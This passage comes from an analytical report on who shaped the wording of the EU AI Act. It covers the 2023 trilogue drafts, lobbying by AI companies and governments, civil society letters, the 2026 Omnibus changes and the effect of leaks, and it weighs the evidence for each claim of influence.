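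Negotiators discussed this text on 21 November, and it became the new basis for the talks. The leaked 6 December draft marks its changes against the 21 November text, so the negotiators' starting point is known here, whereas the first author of most wording in the Act has to be inferred.

The governments met again on 23 November to look for a common position, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. On 27 November the presidency told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports. Yet the draft dated 28 November contained binding duties and fines. The likeliest explanation is that the ambassadors were not due to discuss a revised mandate until 1 December, so the presidency could not yet offer Parliament what the three governments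 opposed, but it could ask the governments for permission to do so.

Parliament's negotiators had meanwhile offered to accept a code of conduct alongside some basic obligations. They wanted binding rules for models with systemic risk, covering cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and compliance with environmental standards. They also suggested criteria that the EU could update as technology changed.

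By 6 December the drafters had limited the evaluation duty to models with systemic risk and added duties on adversarial testing and energy reporting for those models. These changes moved the text towards Parliament's offer. The evaluation duty now applied to fewer companies, because Parliament had asked for less on evaluation than the presidency had drafted. Parliament is therefore a plausible source of the changes, but the evidence is a journalist's summary of its offer, and no participant appears to have confirmed the link.

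### The final session and French resistance

The last trilogue began on 6 December and took about 36 hours. The negotiators had 21 open issues to settle, according to Social Europe's *The AI Act*. The IAPP reported that they still strongly disagreed about law enforcement near the end.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in November that foundation models, biometric surveillance by the police and the division of enforcement powers were "interlinked" and had to be solved in parallel. One side may therefore have conceded something on models in return for something on policing, in which case the drafts of the model chapter would show only the concession on models.

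According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, journalists at Investigate Europe obtained internal documents from the negotiations showing that France and other governments had successfully campaigned to weaken the limits on surveillance. France's role in these security exemptions is better documented than its role in any single sentence of the final rules on models.

French President Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal within days, and his officials were still seeking changes in January 2024. France could not have blocked the text alone, because a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the EU's population, but they would still have needed a fourth country. All 27 governments endorsed the text on 2 February, according to White & Case's *The pre-final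 text of the EU's AI Act leaked online*.

Some of the wording became easier on developers around this time. The change from "approval" to "assessment" for developers outside the code of practice would have suited France, but it looks like the work of the lawyer-linguists. The recital on training-data summaries gained a reference to trade secrets at some point after 6 December, which would also have suited France. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had complained that the Act should not force him to disclose trade secrets, and the German association Bitkom had made the same complaint. Because several parties made the same request, it is impossible to tell from the wording alone whose request succeeded.

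### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, "tipped the scales" against strict rules for models. It draws on work by two other lobby watchdogs, the Observatoire des Multinationales and LobbyControl.

Both Mistral and Aleph Alpha had access to senior officials. Just over two months after it was founded, Mistral met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and in 2022, while still in office, he had said that "we need more regulation". France's ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the German cabinet's summer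 retreat.

The most direct testimony comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up, Dust. After he and Mistral's representatives had dinner with Macron, Polu wrote that for the first time he had been able to say something one week and see the state announce something based on it the next. His account is unusually frank, but it describes an announcement and does not show that he influenced a clause in an EU law.

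The wording of the November 2023 non-paper from Italy, France and Germany cannot be traced to any one company. The three governments wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Aleph Alpha made much the same argument in lobby papers obtained by LobbyControl, insisting that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave models alone. But Microsoft had used closer wording in March 2023, when it asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Even before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had argued along the same lines.

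The statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed in October also contradicts the non-paper on tiers. The signatories were "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach" and objected mainly to defining the upper tier by computing power, while the governments opposed having two tiers at all. Either Aleph Alpha told ministers something different in private or Germany went further than the company had publicly asked. The Act then adopted both tiers and the computing threshold, so Aleph Alpha lost on the point its statement had argued in most detail.

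Germany also had its own reasons to favour a domestic AI industry. In April 2023, before any of those 12 meetings, an internal economy ministry memo recommended making the ministry "visible" in the field because of the wide media coverage. Fortune (2023) called the German government an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch. Lobbying by a company the government already wanted to promote probably made the opposition firmer and better informed, but it is less clear that the lobbying created it.

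After the deal, Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable for us" and Andrulis welcomed "significant improvements on the finish line". These remarks show only that the companies could accept the result, although campaigners quote them as proof of influence.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and several Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* confirms that the two companies were negotiating while Mistral was lobbying. The overlap establishes that they shared an interest at the time, but not that Microsoft directed what Mistral said.

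### OpenAI's white paper

In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials in the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper on the draft Act. TIME published the paper after obtaining documents under freedom of information rules (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). OpenAI made several requests, with mixed results.

OpenAI asked the EU not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Three months later, the Council instead voted to extend adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses. OpenAI got most of what it wanted only in December 2023, when Article Z was removed. By then, Google, Microsoft and others had made similar arguments.

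It also asked for the removal of an amendment under which a system would be high-risk if it produced text or images that could falsely pass as human work. The amendment was absent from the text that Parliament adopted in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME. However, Axel Voss and other MEPs on the right had independently opposed a similar plan by Parliament's own lead negotiators, so the amendment had opponents with votes. (TIME called the June text "final", but it was only Parliament's mandate for the trilogues.)

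OpenAI asked that small tasks in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or exam questions that a person would then select, not count as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said that an exemption added afterwards "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The idea resembles the Council's "purely accessory" test of December 2022, but governments were also debating such a filter that year, so OpenAI may have been supporting something already under discussion.

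An OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute that the company had made the requests, replying that it had described its approach "at the request of policymakers" and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A Commission source with direct knowledge of a June 2022 meeting between OpenAI and EU officials told TIME that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

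Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several lobby papers through requests to the Swedish government. The papers contain demands from the trilogue period that are precise enough to check against the law.

| Request in 2023 | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Granted in Article 55, though the code requires outside testing in most cases |
| Exempt foundation models not placed on the market | Microsoft | Largely granted, for research before release |
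| Let companies assess internally whether a system is high-risk, and show the assessment on request | Microsoft | Granted, but with registration |
| Refer to "energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact" | Microsoft | Partly: developers record energy consumption |
| Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Refused |
| Remove the copyright disclosure | Microsoft, Google | Refused, and extended to all general-purpose models |
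| Reject the tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |

Microsoft's position matches the negotiated outcome most closely on self-assessment. Microsoft argued that authorities lacked the resources to handle notifications and should see assessments only on request, and the negotiators replaced Parliament's notification procedure with an arrangement much like that. But the Commission suggested the compromise filter, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes how companies had lobbied for self-assessment since the initial drafting. On independent experts, Microsoft had an influential ally in the US government, which had asked in August 2023 that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

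Lobbyists can also take wording from negotiators. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft sent governments an "updated position" that asked the EU to focus only on "the most capable category of models". The press first reported the presidency's tiers four days later, and Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside knowledge. This is plausible, although Google had already asked for a focus on "the most capable foundation models" in early September. If Microsoft did have inside knowledge, its paper was partly a response to the draft, and similar wording in the two would not show that Microsoft influenced the draft.

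Meta made the most detailed proposals. It sent governments a 134-page document in the same four-column format the negotiators used, with "Meta's suggestion" in the last column and a justification for each change. Comparing that column with the adopted Act row by row would measure Meta's influence far better than counting its meetings.

The counts are still striking. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, and 185 of them, or 67%, were with companies and trade associations. For senior Commission officials the figure was 84 out of 97. Civil society had twelve of those meetings and academics had one. (The group's later article gives the corporate share for 2023 as 78%, while 84 out of 97 is 87%. The later figure may cover the full year or count trade associations differently.)

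These numbers show who had the chance to persuade, but they predict outcomes badly. Parliament registered 225 of its 277 meetings before the vote in June 2023, and then voted for binding duties on every foundation model. Corporate Europe Observatory sees even that vote as a success for lobbyists, because Parliament had dropped an earlier plan to treat such models as high-risk. The group's verdict that the companies had "largely succeeded" came out in November 2023, before the final trilogue restored binding duties.

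Apple, TikTok and DIGITALEUROPE rejected the group's more general claims that they had lobbied to weaken human rights protections, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google and Meta did not respond. A similar dispute followed over the code of practice. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) relays the group's claim that companies had pressed the Commission for a weaker code, and reports that the US mission to the EU had written to object to the code. Neither point shows who asked the drafting experts to change a particular risk.

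### Researchers and civil society

Open letters easily pass the first test, since their signatories publish exactly what they want, but they often fail on timing. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) reports that AI experts warned the German government on 28 November 2023 that a law without rules for foundation models would be "a historic failure". The presidency's draft with binding duties has the same date, so the letter cannot have caused it. The letter may have made Germany less willing to hold out the following week, but no released document shows that.

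Amnesty International had appealed to the three governments the day before. Six industry associations wrote to the negotiators that same Monday, asking for "a process of co-regulation" and objecting to extra copyright duties. The draft of 28 November allowed developers to cite "self- or co-regulatory instruments", but the letter was sent only one day earlier, which is again too short a gap to suggest that it led to the wording. The negotiators had deleted the phrase by 6 December and kept the copyright duties.

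Campaigners clearly failed to stop the filter for high-risk systems, which more than a hundred organisations had asked the negotiators to drop. They seemed to do better in 2026, when most product laws stayed in Section A. The Next Web (2026) reports that over 40 organisations wrote to Parliament in mid-April to oppose changes that would weaken protection in areas such as medical AI. But the governments had already refused to move all the product laws at a Council meeting on 1 April, so the letter could not have influenced that decision, though it could have influenced Parliament's willingness to compromise.

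The letter that negotiators of the Act sent to the Commission in March 2025 is more likely to have influenced the wording. Within four months, the final code of practice had moved partway towards their demand, though the experts who drafted it still rejected their reading of the law.

### Tracing the 2026 wording to governments

The Omnibus left a better record of what individual governments wanted. On 11 February 2026, the Council collected 226 pages of reactions to the first compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Agence Europe reported that the second compromise followed within days and limited the AI Office's powers. This sequence supports the view that governments collectively caused those limits, but it does not show which governments were responsible.

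In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark and Ireland both favoured fixed dates for the high-risk rules, which the law includes. But Denmark was welcoming a decision the presidency had already made in the draft, so its comment is evidence that it supported the dates, not that it proposed them.

The presidency's draft moved the duty to promote AI literacy from employers to governments and the Commission. Estonia objected, and suggested that public authorities should instead "support providers and deployers" in developing AI skills. The Council's mandate two weeks later left out this suggestion, but Parliament put the duty on employers back. The final Article 4 keeps that duty and has authorities support employers, much as Estonia wanted, though there is no sign that Estonia's comment influenced the result.

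The "Text Origin" labels in the four-column document attached to the Council of the European Union's note of 17 April identify institutions or columns, never delegations. When all the columns have the same words, the label is "Commission Proposal". An idea in the Commission's column could therefore have started with a government without the labels showing it. Germany reminded its colleagues that it had sent in a position paper on 23 October 2025, almost four weeks before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

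The note's package on regulated products draws on "the suggestions of some delegations", but the note does not identify them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation*, reported that governments "largely" opposed integrating AI rules into product laws. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*, Germany backed Parliament's centre-right on this issue. No released text shows that Germany chose the machinery exemption, though that position and the size of its machinery industry would make it a natural candidate. The exemption could also have come from elsewhere, since Parliament had asked for all twelve laws to move and the presidency had named machinery as a possible concession.

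### The ban on AI-made sexual images

The dates conflict with A&O Shearman's claim that no mandate before the trilogues included the ban on "nudifier" systems, which create sexual images of real people without their consent.

Governments had until 26 February 2026 to comment on the second compromise text. In its comments, Belgium supported "the Spanish proposal to include a new prohibited AI system" in Article 5 and said the Council's lawyers were analysing it. Slovenia also attributed the initiative to Spain. Ireland wanted a ban that covered both child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Finland opposed adding any new prohibitions because they could delay the Omnibus. The first trilogue took place on 26 March.

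The comments alone prove only that governments were discussing a ban. The presidency's note of 17 April shows that the ban was in the Council's position before the trilogues began, because it refers to the "original Council text" and the Council had adopted its mandate on 13 March. A&O Shearman would have been right if it had said that the Commission's proposal lacked such a ban.

Other governments credited Spain in writing at the time, so it has a strong claim to the proposal, but its claim to the final wording is weaker. In the trilogues, the two sides agreed that the ban should cover both kinds of material and be narrowly framed. The presidency then revised the text after further written comments from the governments, and the institutions' legal services could still adjust it.

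### What political scientists have found

*The Corridors of Power in Brussels* (Egendal, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Aarhus University, reviews 100 articles on trilogues. Most research finds that results are on average closer to the Council's position than to Parliament's, although the two have formally equal powers. Scholars disagree about whether trilogues cause this. Some find that Parliament does better in informal talks than in the formal procedure, while others think it is at a disadvantage because professional diplomats are more practised at last-minute drafting than politicians.

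The November 2023 deadlock only partly fits this pattern. The governments obtained lighter duties than Parliament had wanted, but not the self-regulation that three of the largest had demanded. One study in Egendal's review found that internal disagreement does not improve the Council's results, and the split among the governments seems to have delayed them without winning them the main point.

Researchers also disagree about how much influence the Commission has. One statistical model predicts results best when it gives the Commission no influence, while some researchers emphasise the Commission's expertise and its ability to form alliances. The AI Act supports the second view, at least for the rules on models, because the Commission's text of 19 November became the basis for the final chapter.

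Another study in the review traced the origin of words in adopted laws. About 63% came from the Commission's proposal, 33% from the stage at which Parliament and the Council prepare their own positions, and only 4% from the trilogues. Egendal points out that the 4% may include the most important or disputed parts. In the AI Act, for example, the negotiators wrote the thresholds and much of the two-tier system after both mandates were complete. Egendal also has a chapter on how bargaining can continue after the supposed final deal, which makes late changes such as "or" in the definition of systemic risk less surprising.

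The review cites evidence that business groups adapt to private talks better than other organisations do. The released papers from 2023 are consistent with this, especially in showing how quickly Microsoft changed its position.

Two student theses from 2025 deal directly with the AI Act. *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis from Vienna, attributes French policy to the country's ambition to build national champions, and German policy to a preference for legal clarity and managing risk. This contrast helps explain the two governments' general approaches, but it explains less well why they signed the same paper in November 2023.

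In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, Wang (2025) argues that the EU softened its rules, after long resisting large technology companies, because small European companies were more persuasive. Wang attributes this to their privileged access, credible information and values closer to the EU's. Wang agrees with Corporate Europe Observatory about Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but contradicts its view that big companies had already swayed Parliament. Wang also exaggerates the EU's retreat by saying that providers of most models were encouraged to self-regulate, when Article 53 imposes binding duties on them.

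### How leaks affected the talks

Leaks in 2023 mattered most to people outside the negotiations. Microsoft may have known about the presidency's tiers before they became public, but Amnesty and most researchers presumably had no such access. Once the press had the non-paper, Amnesty and the researchers could respond within ten days, before the final trilogue. Publicity did not always help, though. After a critical paper by Parliament's lawyers on the high-risk filter leaked in October 2023, the negotiators adjusted the filter slightly but kept it.

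The leak of January 2024 came too late to reopen much of the text. Bertuzzi published the text, citing "the massive public attention" to the Act, the IAPP reported. This gave outsiders eleven days to read it before the governments voted, but it led to no known change in the wording.

A leak in April 2026 could have affected the bargaining. Five days before the second trilogue, Bertuzzi reported where the governments were firm and where they would be flexible. A negotiator who knows the other side is willing to concede more has little reason to accept its first offer. The session on 28 April failed over regulated products, and two days later the presidency sent the ambassadors a new note, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026). The deal in May moved machinery to Section B, in line with the largest concession the presidency had listed. Parliament might have held out for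 that even without the leak, since it had first asked for much more.
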